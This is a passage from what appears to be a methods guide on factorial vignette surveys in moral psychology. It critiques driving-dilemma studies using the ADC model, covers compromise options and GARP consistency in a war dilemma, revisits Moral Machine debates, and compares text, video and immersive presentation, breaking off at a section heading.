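The yellow-light scenario needs only eight vignettes, but five factors with three levels each would require 243 (3⁵), and a sixth such factor would raise that to 729.

Auspurg and Hinz recommend that at least five people rate each vignette. With only one rater, a low score could reflect the vignette or a harsh rater. For 243 vignettes, this means at least 1,215 ratings. Researchers often divide the universe into *decks* and give each respondent one deck. With 27 decks of nine vignettes, 135 people would meet the minimum.

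The alternative is to use only a fraction of the universe. Researchers in Rossi's tradition favour drawing it at random. Giving each respondent a different random deck covers more of the universe, while having many respondents rate the same decks makes it easier to compare people. But factors can be correlated by chance in a small random draw, so some researchers select the fraction deliberately to keep the design as orthogonal and balanced as possible.

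Using a fraction can mix up effects that the full design would keep apart. Suppose the yellow-light researchers had used only these four of their eight vignettes:

- caring parent, stops, child arrives on time
- caring parent, speeds up, accident
- abusive parent, stops, accident
- abusive parent, speeds up, child arrives on time

In these four vignettes, the child arrives on time only when character and deed match, either both good or both bad, so the effect of the outcome can't be separated from the interaction between character and deed. Statisticians call this *aliasing*, and it happens here even though every level appears twice and no two factors are correlated. In the real data, a good outcome added about 1.4 points, and the interaction made matching vignettes score about 0.7 points higher than mismatched ones. The four vignettes would therefore give an outcome effect of about 2.1 points,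 and nobody could tell from the ratings that a third of it came from the interaction.

Larger fractions reduce the problem. With five three-level factors, a well-chosen third of the universe (81 vignettes) separates all main effects and two-way interactions from one another. A ninth (27 vignettes) still separates the main effects from one another but aliases some of them with interactions. Software can search for a good fraction, although Kleinewiese found that its designs did not always match the textbook definition of their type. A researcher should check which effects are aliased before collecting data.

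It also helps to give every factor the same number of levels. Dülmer (2015) notes that when factors have different numbers of levels, such as two, three and five, there is often no orthogonal fraction of a reasonable size. With one factor of each kind, for example, the pairs of levels from any two factors can all appear equally often only if the number of vignettes is a multiple of 30, and there are only 30 possible vignettes.

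### Writing and pretesting the text

Researchers usually write the vignettes by drafting one story with a few gaps and filling each gap with one of two or three phrases. The rest of the story, including the order of events, stays the same.

Even then, one phrase can change several facts. In the syphilis story, the bad outcome is that the man is ill and his wife has symptoms. A lower rating could reflect sympathy for the wife, or the belief that he had probably infected her.

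Readers also draw conclusions about one factor from another. When Dubljević and colleagues asked people to think aloud while reading, several doubted the loyalty of the husband who lied about the diagnosis, saying that perhaps he had been faithful only because he never had the chance to cheat. The design kept loyalty and lying uncorrelated, but for these readers the lie changed what the loyalty meant. Researchers can't prevent such inferences entirely, but they should know about them before explaining an interaction between factors.

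The 2018 pretests show how many stories can fail. The researchers began with seven:

- Four experts reviewed the stories, and the team dropped one as implausible.
- Eighteen people thought aloud while reading the remaining six. Two stories needed so much clarification that the team dropped them.
- Philosophers recruited online judged the agent, the deed or the outcome separately, rating how "bad", "immoral" or "horrible" it was. In two of the last four stories, the good and bad versions did not differ as intended.

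The last step is a *manipulation check*, a test of whether respondents noticed the intended difference. Suppose a researcher changes a driver's character and the ratings of his driving stay the same. Respondents may not care about character, or they may not have found the "bad" driver particularly bad. To find out which, the researcher has to ask a separate question about the driver himself.

### Assigning vignettes to respondents

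A respondent can read every version of a story or just one. Reading all of them produces more data per person and allows comparisons within each person. In the first 2018 experiment, 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story, producing 4,200 ratings. But people who read eight nearly identical stories soon notice what is changing, and may start to rate the differences rather than each story on its own.

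The second experiment therefore gave each person only one version. The deed still had the largest effect and the outcome the smallest, and Dubljević and colleagues conclude that learning and contrast effects had not influenced the first experiment. This is true of the ranking but probably not of the sizes, since the outcome effect more than doubled, from 0.55 to 1.21, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. Perhaps people who see both outcomes side by side decide that the man deserves no credit for good luck.

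### Why one story is not enough

In the 2018 experiments, the syphilis story was the only one with low stakes and the plane story was the only one with high stakes. Any difference in responses to the two could be due to the stakes, the levels, or the subject, since one story is about marriage and the other about a hijacking. Adding respondents would not separate these explanations, because they would all read the same two stories.

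Researchers who want to draw conclusions about a topic such as traffic morality should treat their stories as a sample from all the equally suitable stories they could have used. Suppose obeying the rule adds 1.5 points on average, but this effect varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 1 point. With two stories, the choice of stories alone gives the estimated average a standard error of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 points, however many people take part. With seven stories, the standard error falls to 0.38 points, and with twenty, to 0.22.

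The analysis has to account for this variation. *Factorial Survey Experiments* warns of potentially serious problems when researchers use ordinary regression and ignore differences between vignettes. The usual remedy is a model that treats both respondents and stories as random samples and allows the effect of each factor to vary between stories.

Researchers can avoid the work of writing and pretesting twenty stories by using a ready-made set, such as the Moral Foundations Vignettes. These are short descriptions of wrongdoing that each violate a single "foundation" of morality, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and come with wrongness ratings from people. The ratings let a researcher choose violations of similar seriousness or compare new respondents with earlier ones. But the set does not cross factors within a story, so if people judge a betrayal more harshly than a theft, the cause could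 be the foundation or anything else that differs between the two descriptions.

### The yellow-light study, step by step

*Morality on the road* used two traffic stories, each in eight versions. One was the yellow-light story, and in the other a man drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. Depending on the version, he is compassionate or resentful towards a stray dog, he obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and he delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

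The researchers recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, through a mailing list and through philosophy departments in the United States and Canada. Of the 306 who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 32 for giving the same answer throughout a set of questions, leaving 274. This rule can remove honest answers because each person gave only four moral ratings, two per story, so someone who found both drivers equally acceptable could look careless.

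Each philosopher read one version of each story, chosen at random, and rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's conduct was "for you personally" and "for society". The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them. About 34 people read each version, well above the minimum of five.

Stopping at the light raised the abusive parent's score by 1.80 points (from 2.87 to 4.67) and the caring parent's by 3.18 (from 4.59 to 7.77). If the effects of character and deed simply added together, a caring parent who stops would score 4.59 + 1.80 = 6.39. The interaction is the 1.38 points by which the actual score exceeds this. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.5 points, so the interaction is probably real, but it could be anywhere from very small to larger than the abusive parent's gain from stopping.

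Outcomes followed a similar pattern. Arriving on time added 2.08 points for the caring parent but only 0.76 for the abusive one. Averaged over the other factors, the deed made a difference of about 2.5 points, character 2.4 and the outcome 1.4.

The extra credit that good people get for good conduct does not appear in every story. In the plane story, the interaction between character and deed was absent or slightly negative. In *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a later test of the ADC model, neither character nor outcome appeared to matter when the deed was bad. In the yellow-light story, the caring parent who sped up still scored 1.7 points higher than the abusive parent who did the same. The ADC model is compatible with all of these patterns because it doesn't specify how its components combine, so none of them is strong evidence for it.

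### What went wrong with the cat

The statistical model explained about 49% of the variance in the ratings for the yellow-light story and about 8% for the cat story. The model fitted a separate average for each of the eight versions in each of three groups of philosophers, which gave it 23 free parameters. With 273 ratings, such a model would explain about 8.5% of the variance (23/272) even if the ratings were random. There is therefore no sign that any of the three factors affected how people judged the trip to the animal hospital.

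The researchers dropped the cat story and repeated their tests on the yellow-light story alone. They call this analysis exploratory and suggest that the cat story may have failed to vary character, deed and outcome effectively. That is possible, since a man's feelings about a stray dog may be weak evidence of what he is like as a driver.

But they had no separate manipulation check. They validated the vignettes by testing whether the moral ratings changed, which the ADC model also predicts. Under this procedure, a story that doesn't fit the model counts as badly written, so the model can hardly fail. The 2018 study avoided this by checking each component separately and dropping the weak stories before the main experiments.

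With the cat story included, the study still provides very little evidence about traffic in general. Suppose that obeying the rule was worth 2.5 points in one story and nothing in the other. The average is 1.25, but with only two stories the 95% confidence interval for traffic stories as a whole runs from about −15 to 17. That interval includes every possible difference, since two ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 can differ by at most 9 points.

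### Lucky and unlucky drivers

Respondents learned what happened but not how likely it was. Two parents can speed up at the same light, with the same visibility and traffic, and only one has an accident. Rating the unlucky parent lower is an example of *moral luck*, in which people judge someone by results the person did not control. A lower rating is even stranger when the parent stopped at the light and had an accident anyway.

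*Morality on the road* acknowledges the problem and adds that a bad outcome may also change the respondent's view of the driver. Respondents who read about an accident may conclude that the driver was careless, so the outcome factor would partly measure perceived character.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. A psychologist may want to know how much luck influences people's judgments. But the researchers hope to inform the programming of self-driving cars, and a car has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. For that purpose it would be better to vary the risk, for example with an empty road in one version and children waiting at the crossing in the other, and to end the story before anything happens.

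### Did the philosophers really agree?

The researchers expected utilitarians to give more weight to outcomes, deontologists to rules and virtue ethicists to character, but they found no significant differences. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, Dubljević says that philosophers of every school reached the same conclusions and that "we can generalize the findings".

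The data are too weak for that. The researchers sorted people into schools by their agreement with 11 statements about what matters morally. They classed only 37 people as deontologists, fewer than five for each version of a story. The 159 "virtue ethicists" agreed with the deontological statements more than the "deontologists" did (5.47 against 5.15 on a seven-point scale), and with the utilitarian statements more than the "utilitarians" did (5.93 against 5.53). Many of them may simply agree with most things. Sorting people this way could easily hide a moderate difference between the schools.

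In the plane story, however, the outcome had a larger effect on people who agreed more with consequentialist statements. The effect was about one point larger for each standard deviation increase in agreement. Moral theories may matter more when lives are at stake, or the 2018 experiment may have detected the difference because it had almost three times as many respondents.

### Is "abusive parent" a fair test of character?

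The label "abusive" describes a trait, but it also implies that the parent has repeatedly done serious wrong, and the victim is sitting in the car. The survey asked respondents to consider all the circumstances, so some may have marked the parent down for the abuse rather than for anything that happened at the traffic light. The "character" factor would then also include a deed and its consequences, which the ADC model is supposed to keep separate from character.

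The label also changes how respondents interpret the rest of the story. They can easily imagine that a caring parent is hurrying because they are worried about the child missing a lesson, while the same hurry in an abusive parent can look like aggression. This difference in interpretation could produce an interaction even if respondents had no general tendency to give good people more credit.

Finally, the levels are badly matched. Child abuse is far worse than speeding up at a yellow light, which is legal in many places if the car enters the intersection before the light turns red. It would be surprising if such a strong contrast in character had no effect. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) reused both stories in *Goodness behind a wheel* and found that readers of the text versions rated breaking the rule *higher* than obeying it. They concede that their character cues may have been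 too strong.

The manipulation is a fair test of whether a driver's character can affect judgments of their driving at all, but not of how much character counts compared with obeying the law.

A milder contrast, such as a patient parent and an irritable one, would better match the severity of the traffic offence. The researcher could also leave out the label and let respondents judge character from behaviour. In *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, participants saw the choices people made and later rated those people's characters. In the first of two studies, the average kindness rating was 0.73 for the good people and 0.33 for the bad ones. A traffic version could show the parent letting another car merge, or refusing to, a few streets before the light, and then ask how kind the parent seemed.

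A third version with no information about the parent's character would also be useful, because the existing study can't show whether the 2.4-point gap between the parents comes from a bonus for caring or a penalty for abuse.

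## Choosing how people may answer

Once the vignettes are ready, the researcher has to decide how respondents can answer. Suppose a river is about to flood a town with 60 homes, and an official can open a gate that diverts the water to a village with 20. Everyone has already left both places, so nobody will be hurt. If she keeps the gate shut, the town loses all its homes and the village loses none. If she opens it fully, the village loses all its homes and the town loses none. If she opens it halfway, each place loses half its homes.

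A researcher could ask about this case in at least five ways:

| Format | Question | Reveals | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Should she open the gate fully or keep it shut? | which of the two the respondent prefers | how strongly, and whether they would prefer a third option |
| Rating | How acceptable is opening it fully, from 1 to 10? | degree of approval | what the respondent would give up for it |
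| Ranking | Put shut, halfway and fully open in order. | the order of all the options | the distances between them, and whether any is acceptable |
| Indifference point | How many town homes must be at risk before flooding the village is acceptable? | the exchange rate between the two harms | outright refusal, unless "never" is a possible answer |
| Menu with a compromise | Should she keep it shut, open it halfway or open it fully? | whether the respondent wants a compromise | strength of preference, and the influence of the menu itself |

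### When to use each format

A forced choice suits decisions that have only two options, or studies of which principle people put first when two conflict. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a German police chief who had to decide whether to threaten a kidnapper with torture to save a boy. He could only make the threat or not, so a compromise option would have made the case less realistic.

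Ratings are better for measuring how much each factor matters, as in the yellow-light study, because they can show a change too small to turn a yes into a no.

Ranking works well for setting priorities among a few options. Ranking four options gives the researcher six pairwise comparisons from one answer. But a respondent who thinks all four are terrible still has to put one of them first.

The indifference point is useful when the researcher wants to know how much of one good people would trade for another. Few people can name a number on the spot, so asking a series of yes/no questions is easier. If someone refuses to flood the village to save 60 homes, the researcher asks about 600. If they accept that, the researcher asks about 200, and continues until the indifference point lies between two fairly close numbers.

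Suppose three respondents have indifference points of 25, 100 and 10,000 homes. A single yes/no question about 60 homes would put the last two in the same group, although one's indifference point is a hundred times the other's. The average, 3,375, is far from all three values, so the median or the average of the logarithms is more informative. The first number in the series can also influence the result, so it should vary between respondents.

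A menu of answers makes sense when the people who face the decision in real life can choose partial actions, for example when they divide money or time.

### The cost of a yes or no

Suppose approval of opening the gate is normally distributed and correlates at 0.30 with scores on an empathy questionnaire. If the researcher records only yes or no, and half of the respondents say yes, the correlation drops to about 0.24.

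To see why, let Z be a respondent's approval, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Code yes as +1 and no as −1. With an even split, this code also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its correlation with Z is the average of Z times the code. That is the average distance of Z from zero:

E|Z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

If empathy is related to the yes/no answer only through approval, and the relation is linear, its correlation shrinks by the same factor, to 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5% significance level, but about 135 to detect 0.24. More than a third of the larger sample is therefore needed only to make up for the yes/no format.

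Uneven splits are worse. If 90% of people say yes, the factor is about 0.58, which is a good reason to avoid cases where nearly everyone agrees.

The calculation assumes that a rating would capture approval perfectly, so it overstates the advantage of real ratings. Researchers can also recover much of the loss by asking each person many yes/no questions and averaging the answers. But they rarely have a good reason to collect ratings and then split them at the median, because the split throws away information.

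### The case against ratings

People use scales differently. Two respondents may have the same opinion of the three gate settings, but one rates them 1, 5 and 9 and the other 4, 5 and 6. Comparing their ratings of one vignette would suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. A researcher can reduce the problem by giving everyone several vignettes and rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread, but rescaling also erases real differences between people with strong views and people with mild ones.

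Respondents may also anchor on the first vignette. Someone who first reads about an official flooding a village out of spite and rates that a 2 has little room left for anything worse. The next official may also look good by comparison. Randomising the order stops anchoring from favouring any vignette on average, but it still adds noise. A few practice vignettes that cover the whole range help more.

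The last problem with ratings is that respondents don't have to make trade-offs. A respondent can give both "protect the village" and "protect the town" a 9. That is a sensible description of what they care about, but it doesn't help the official decide what to do with the gate.

### Wrong, permissible, blameworthy, or what I would do

The wording of the question matters as much as the answer scale. A respondent may think the official is permitted but not required to open the gate. They would say yes to both "May she open it?" and "May she keep it shut?" but would have no good answer to "Should she open it?"

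Judgments of wrongness and blame can also differ. If an engineer told the official that the village was empty farmland, a respondent may think opening the gate was wrong but hardly blame her. If she opened it to ruin a rival who lives in the village, the respondent may blame her severely even though opening it was the right decision.

Asking respondents what they would do themselves brings in further considerations, such as fear of being sued or owning a house in the village. The CNI studies also found that people answer this question differently from the question of whether an act is acceptable. A researcher who switches between the two from one vignette to the next can therefore mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the story.

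### A war with a middle option

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, built a sacrificial dilemma with compromise options. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, which started it. A can fight only B's army, in which case millions of soldiers will die, about half of them on each side. It can also bomb B's cities, which kills civilians but makes B surrender sooner, or it can combine the two. In one scenario, the participants chose the deaths that felt morally right to them from this menu:

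- 6 million soldiers and no civilians
- 5 million soldiers and 1 million civilians
- 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians
- 2 million soldiers and 3 million civilians
- no soldiers and 4 million civilians

The first option spares all the civilians but has the highest death toll. The last has the lowest toll but kills as many civilians as possible. The three in between are compromises.

Across the 21 scenarios, the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen scenarios offered at least one compromise, while six forced a choice between the extremes. The participants, 1,745 American adults, answered two versions of every scenario. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

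Overall, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. This is a generous measure, because one compromise in 30 opportunities is enough to count. In the baseline version, 64% compromised at least once, and 85% of those did so three or more times, or about 54% of all participants in that version.

The participants who compromised in a given version did so in 58% of the scenarios that allowed it. Someone clicking at random would compromise about 50% of the time, because the longer menus consist mostly of compromises. The frequency of compromises is therefore weak evidence that people meant them.

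The answers changed with the stakes, which is more telling. The curve Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average baseline answers implies saving about 43% of the soldiers when each civilian death saves 1.17 soldiers, and 69% when it saves 3.5. The fitted weight on civilian lives, where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, was 0.61 in the baseline version. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

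### Testing whether the compromises are consistent

Guzmán and colleagues used a test from economics, the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP), to find out whether individual participants were weighing the two groups' lives or just clicking. Under GARP, a person's choices from different menus should not contradict one another.

Return to the floodgate, and suppose that the official can no longer keep it shut. A respondent gives these two answers:

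| Version | Halfway open | Fully open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | saves 10 village homes and 30 town homes | saves 60 town homes | halfway |
| Second | saves 10 village homes and 30 town homes | saves 50 town homes | fully |

The first answer implies that the halfway opening is at least as good as a full opening that saves 60 town homes. Saving 60 is better than saving 50, so the halfway opening must also be better than a full opening that saves 50. But in the second version the respondent switched to the full opening, even though it now saved only 50 homes and nothing else had changed.

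GARP extends this to chains of choices. If someone's choices imply, directly or through a chain, that x is at least as good as y, none of their other choices may imply that y is better than x. The test assumes that saving more people in one group is an improvement if the other group does no worse. Without an assumption like this, any set of answers would pass, because the respondent might be indifferent between all the options.

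Across the 21 scenarios, a participant could commit up to 152 violations. One slip can cause several violations because each choice is linked to many others. In an example from the study's supplement, three choices create a cycle through five outcomes, which counts as 15 violations.

The table compares the participants' baseline answers with those of simulated respondents:

| Respondents | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
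|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: react to the stakes like the average participant, otherwise random | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent, with one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: consistent extreme answers, with random compromises mixed in | 39% | 62% | 3 |

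The last row represents people who always want an extreme and choose compromises only by accident. Real compromisers were much more consistent than that, so most of them probably meant their answers.

### Does consistency reveal a moral trade-off system?

Guzmán and colleagues go further and propose that the mind has a "moral trade-off system", which unconsciously rates how right each possible outcome is and selects the highest-rated one available. They argue that conscious reasoning could not have done this because a participant would have had to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. They also claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP.

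But a very simple rule can produce 15 compromises and no violations in the 21 scenarios. The participant always picks the middle option on the menu or, when there is no single middle option, whichever of the options nearest the middle saves more soldiers. This works because the rule's choices happen to maximise a simple score, civilians spared multiplied by soldiers saved, with total survivors as a tie-breaker. A participant can follow the rule consciously without remembering any earlier answer.

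People sometimes adopt rules to look consistent. Guzmán and colleagues mention economists in an earlier study who chose the same extreme every time to avoid embarrassing violations.

A habit of picking the middle option can't explain all the results of the war study. Participants saved more soldiers when each civilian death achieved more, and 78% changed at least some answers when the civilians or soldiers became willing participants. But GARP alone cannot distinguish this habit from weighing lives. A researcher could separate the two with lopsided menus, such as four options that kill very few civilians and one that kills millions. Someone weighing lives should choose much the same outcome as before, if it is still available, while someone who picks the middle should choose whichever outcome is now in the middle.

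The study was also meant to test Greene's dual-process theory. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the emotional alarm against harming people is non-negotiable, so no middle ground would feel right. They called the idea speculative and asked for a test. The war study is fairly strong evidence against their idea, although killing a million civilians from the air may not set off the same alarm as pushing one man off a bridge.

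Greene replied in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023) that his theory can accommodate both compromises and responses to the stakes. He cited a 2014 paper in which he and Amitai Shenhav described how people integrate emotional aversion with utilitarian assessments.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had not addressed their main finding, which was that people's compromises were consistent. They point out that the 2014 paper measured only how acceptable people found extreme actions, and that its model doesn't predict how many civilians someone would sacrifice when a compromise is available. Simulated respondents who responded only to the stakes had a median of 45 violations, so responding to the stakes isn't enough to produce consistent compromises either.

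Greene is right that a two-process theory can allow compromises, as long as it drops the non-negotiable alarm. But it then has to specify how the two processes combine, or it will fit almost any pattern of answers. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue more broadly, in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, that the assumptions behind the usual experiments make the theory impossible to falsify. In a separate commentary, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one and that the theory needs revision. He still thinks strong evidence supports distinct emotional and rational processes, mainly from studies of people with brain lesions.

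Whichever side of this argument is right, if the researchers had used only the six scenarios without a compromise, they would have recorded every answer as utilitarian or deontological, including those of the 64% who chose a compromise when they could. The forced choices did detect the influence of the stakes, since more people chose to save the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. They were adequate for learning what influences people's judgments, but not which outcome people think is best.

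### Adding "treat them equally"

The Moral Machine had a similar problem, because visitors could not ask the car to ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse. The other group could also choose a car that treats the lives of men and women equally.

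In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women. In the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Both results are possible if people care only very slightly about the victims' gender, because a forced choice turns that slight preference into a large majority. The 87.7% measures how many people lean towards women, but not how strongly.

The Moral Machine is less vulnerable to this problem because its crashes vary several features at once. A slight preference for women will seldom decide a crash that also differs in the number of people killed. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) defend their method on the grounds that it measures priorities against one another. They classify the preference for women as weak, which fits Bigman and Gray's result.

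They also object to the wording of the third option. The first two options mention killing, while "treat equally" sounds entirely pleasant. The same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and fewer people would choose it with that wording.

Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study of 843 Americans. They reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording matters. But large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

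In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considers only things like the number of victims to one that also considers age, gender and status. This is weaker evidence about any single personal feature, because the second car used all three together. Someone who wanted cars to favour children but not rich people would have had to reject it.

The results on age are the hardest to reconcile. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Awad and colleagues argue that Moral Machine visitors who felt this way could have ignored age and decided based on other features. But if 80% had done so and the other 20% had always saved the young, the effect of age would have been 0.20, and the effect in the Moral Machine data was 0.49.

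Differences between the samples could explain part of the gap. It is also likely that many people who want a policy of equal treatment would still save the child when they have to pick one of two victims. Deciding whom to save in a single crash is different from setting a rule for all cars, so a person can answer the two questions differently without being confused.

Awad and colleagues offer a third set of answers, from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After judging the crash scenarios, 585,531 visitors used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The preferences for saving humans, more people, younger people and law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. For gender, fitness, inaction and sparing pedestrians over passengers, the most common answer was equal treatment.

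Social status was the only feature for which visitors' slider answers clearly differed from their choices in the crash dilemmas. Visitors had tended to save high-status characters, but on the slider they most often chose to treat people equally regardless of status. Bigman and Gray's respondents also rejected using status, so the forced choices were a poor guide to the policy people want. Awad and colleagues suggest that the forced choices reveal an implicit bias that visitors would not want cars to act on.

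The sliders are less convincing on age because the website set each one to an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their earlier choices, and visitors may have anchored on that estimate. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider, but for one of the nine features only about a third (190,862) moved the slider. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at sliders that visitors had moved, but people who start from an anchor often adjust too little. A better test would show no marker on the slider until the visitor clicks on it, and would state at both ends and at the midpoint who could die.

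## Text, video or virtual reality

After choosing the answer format, the researcher has to decide how to present the story. Most studies use text, but some show animated clips, and others put people in a headset or a room with images on every wall. The usual argument for video and virtual reality is ecological validity, since people normally see a driver run a light rather than read about it, though changing the medium can also change the story.

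Suppose a vignette describes a parent who is often cruel to her son and who speeds up at a yellow light. Readers aren't told how fast she is going or whether anyone is waiting to cross, so they can imagine these details, but an animator has to choose them. The animator also has to convey her cruelty through specific acts, so viewers see mistreatment that readers are only told about. The text and the clip have the same factor levels, but the parent may seem much worse in the clip.

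Virtual reality adds a viewpoint and often lets people act. In *Decision Making in Virtual Reality*, Domurat distinguishes immersion, how far the equipment replaces a person's real surroundings, from presence, the person's sense of being in the scene. Presence includes both the feeling of being in the place and the feeling that the events are really happening. A headset can make people feel they are in the place even if the events are unconvincing. Researchers also use "virtual reality" for scenes shown on an ordinary screen, but findings from those may not carry over to a headset.

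### The same drivers in text and on video

Cecchini and colleagues compared text and video using slightly adapted versions of the yellow-light and cat stories. They emailed nearly 4,000 people who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. About half of those who took part read the stories, and the rest watched animated clips in an online survey. Of the 796 recruits, 457 remained after the researchers excluded 208 for leaving too much blank, 96 for giving nearly the same answer throughout, and 35 flagged by a bot detector. The exclusion rates were similar for text (44%) and video (41%), so they probably don't explain the differences between the groups.

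Each ethicist rated one version of each story from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points the better version of each factor added to the rating.

| Factor | Text | Video | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 1.06 | 3.72 | 2.39 |
| Following the rule | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| Good outcome | 1.97 | 0.13 | 1.05 |

The pooled result in the last column is misleading for rule-following. Viewers rated drivers who followed the rule higher and readers rated them lower, so the two effects cancel out. A Bayesian comparison favoured a model with no overall effect by about 13 to 1, but that model is accurate only for the average, not for either group. A researcher who looked only at the pooled result would wrongly conclude that ethicists don't care whether drivers obey traffic rules.

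Video lowered the ratings of bad drivers from 3.95 to 2.25 and raised those of good drivers by less, about one point. The clips open with striking scenes in which the bad parent mistreats a child and the bad driver in the cat story is violent towards a stray dog. A factor's effect depends on how far apart its levels are, so the larger effect of character may come from these scenes rather than from video itself. A text describing the same mistreatment in detail might have had much the same effect.

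The outcome result is more surprising, since a collision ought to be more striking on screen than in a sentence. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that the opening scenes distracted viewers from the collisions, which were minor anyway. Distraction can't be the whole explanation, because the driver's decision to follow or break the rule also comes after the opening scene, and it raised ratings on video. The text may also have made the consequences of the accident clearer, since readers can learn from a sentence that the child missed school, while viewers of a small collision may have to work them out.

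### Why did readers prefer rule-breakers?

The negative effect of rule-following in the text group is the hardest result to explain. In *Morality on the road*, philosophers who read nearly the same vignettes rated stopping at the yellow light about 2.5 points higher than speeding up. The 95% confidence interval for the new text result runs from about −1.8 to −1.0, so chance does not plausibly explain the reversal. The 2025 researchers had recommended refining or replacing the failed cat story, but the 2026 study used it again.

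The published result pools the two stories, which makes the reversal harder to trace to either one. If stopping at the yellow light still added 2.5 points, obeying the stop sign in the cat story would have to subtract about 2 × 1.37 + 2.5 = 5.2 points for the two stories to average −1.37. A drop that large is hard to believe, so the effect in the yellow-light story probably shrank or reversed as well.

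Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, but they offer three suggestions. Text may make rule-breaking less noticeable than character and outcome, or readers may have seen the violations as trivial. Either could reduce the effect to zero, but neither explains why breaking the rule would *improve* a rating. The remaining suggestion is that readers imagined circumstances that justified the violation, which might better explain the improvement. But the readers in 2025 could have imagined the same things, and they preferred drivers who followed the rule.

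A better explanation would involve something that changed between the studies. The 2026 sample came from a bioethics journal's mailing list, while the 2025 sample consisted of philosophers. The small changes to the vignettes could also have mattered. Or someone may have swapped the labels for following and breaking the rule in the text data. Nothing in the paper indicates such a mistake, but reversing the sign would give an effect of 1.37 points, close to the 1.25 expected from averaging the effects for the 2025 stories (2.5 and roughly zero). Checking the labels in the raw data would be easy. Unless that check settles the matter, the text result needs a replication before anyone uses it to argue that readers and viewers have opposite views about traffic rules.

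### Fifteen clips in a 360-degree room

Cecchini and colleagues also ran a study in a room where eight projectors surrounded up to 25 students at a time with moving images. After exclusions, 146 of the 206 students remained. The researchers added three stories to the original two. In one, a cow crosses the road while a man is driving his pregnant wife to hospital. In another, a driver has to make way for an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. In the third, a fire marshal deals with a riot. Each student rated 15 clips, three per story, for how acceptable the conduct was to them personally and for society.

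| Factor | Personal rating, points added | Social rating, points added |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | 3.27 | 2.83 |
| Following the rule | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Good outcome | 0.73 | 0.83 |

For personal ratings, the effect of character was 1.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for rule-following and 0.26 for outcome. All three effects are in the direction the ADC model predicts. The researchers find it encouraging that the results fit the model better as the setting becomes more realistic. However, no students read a text version, and the students differed from the ethicists in training, the stories they saw and how many clips they rated. Any of these differences could explain why the outcome mattered again. The 2025 study also found all three effects with text alone, in the yellow-light story.

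In the ethicists' study, personal and social ratings had correlated at more than 0.88, so the researchers averaged them. Among the students, the average personal rating was 5.69 and the average social rating was 5.18. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between the two ratings, was only 0.35, so the researchers analysed them separately.

The 0.35 may exaggerate the disagreement between personal and social ratings. It is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between students, or 2.43 / (2.43 + 4.42). If the rest of the variance includes differences between clips, the figure could be low even if each student's two ratings of each clip were almost identical. The table shows similar effects for both ratings, which suggests that the choice between them matters little for the main conclusions.

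The researchers also left out the version of each story in which everything is good and the one in which everything is bad. Of the three remaining versions where the driver follows the rule, two have a bad driver and two have a bad outcome. Where the driver breaks the rule, two of the three have a good driver and two have a good outcome. Simply averaging the clips on each side would therefore make rule-following look worse than it is. With the personal effects in the table, the difference would be:

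0.88 − (3.27 + 0.73) / 3 = −0.45

This may explain why students whom a questionnaire classed as deontologists rated drivers who followed the rule 0.39 points *lower* than drivers who broke it. If the researchers simply averaged the ratings of the clips, the missing versions could have produced this result even if these students approved of following rules. The effects in the table should not have this problem, because they come from a model that includes all three factors.

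### Pushing a man in a headset

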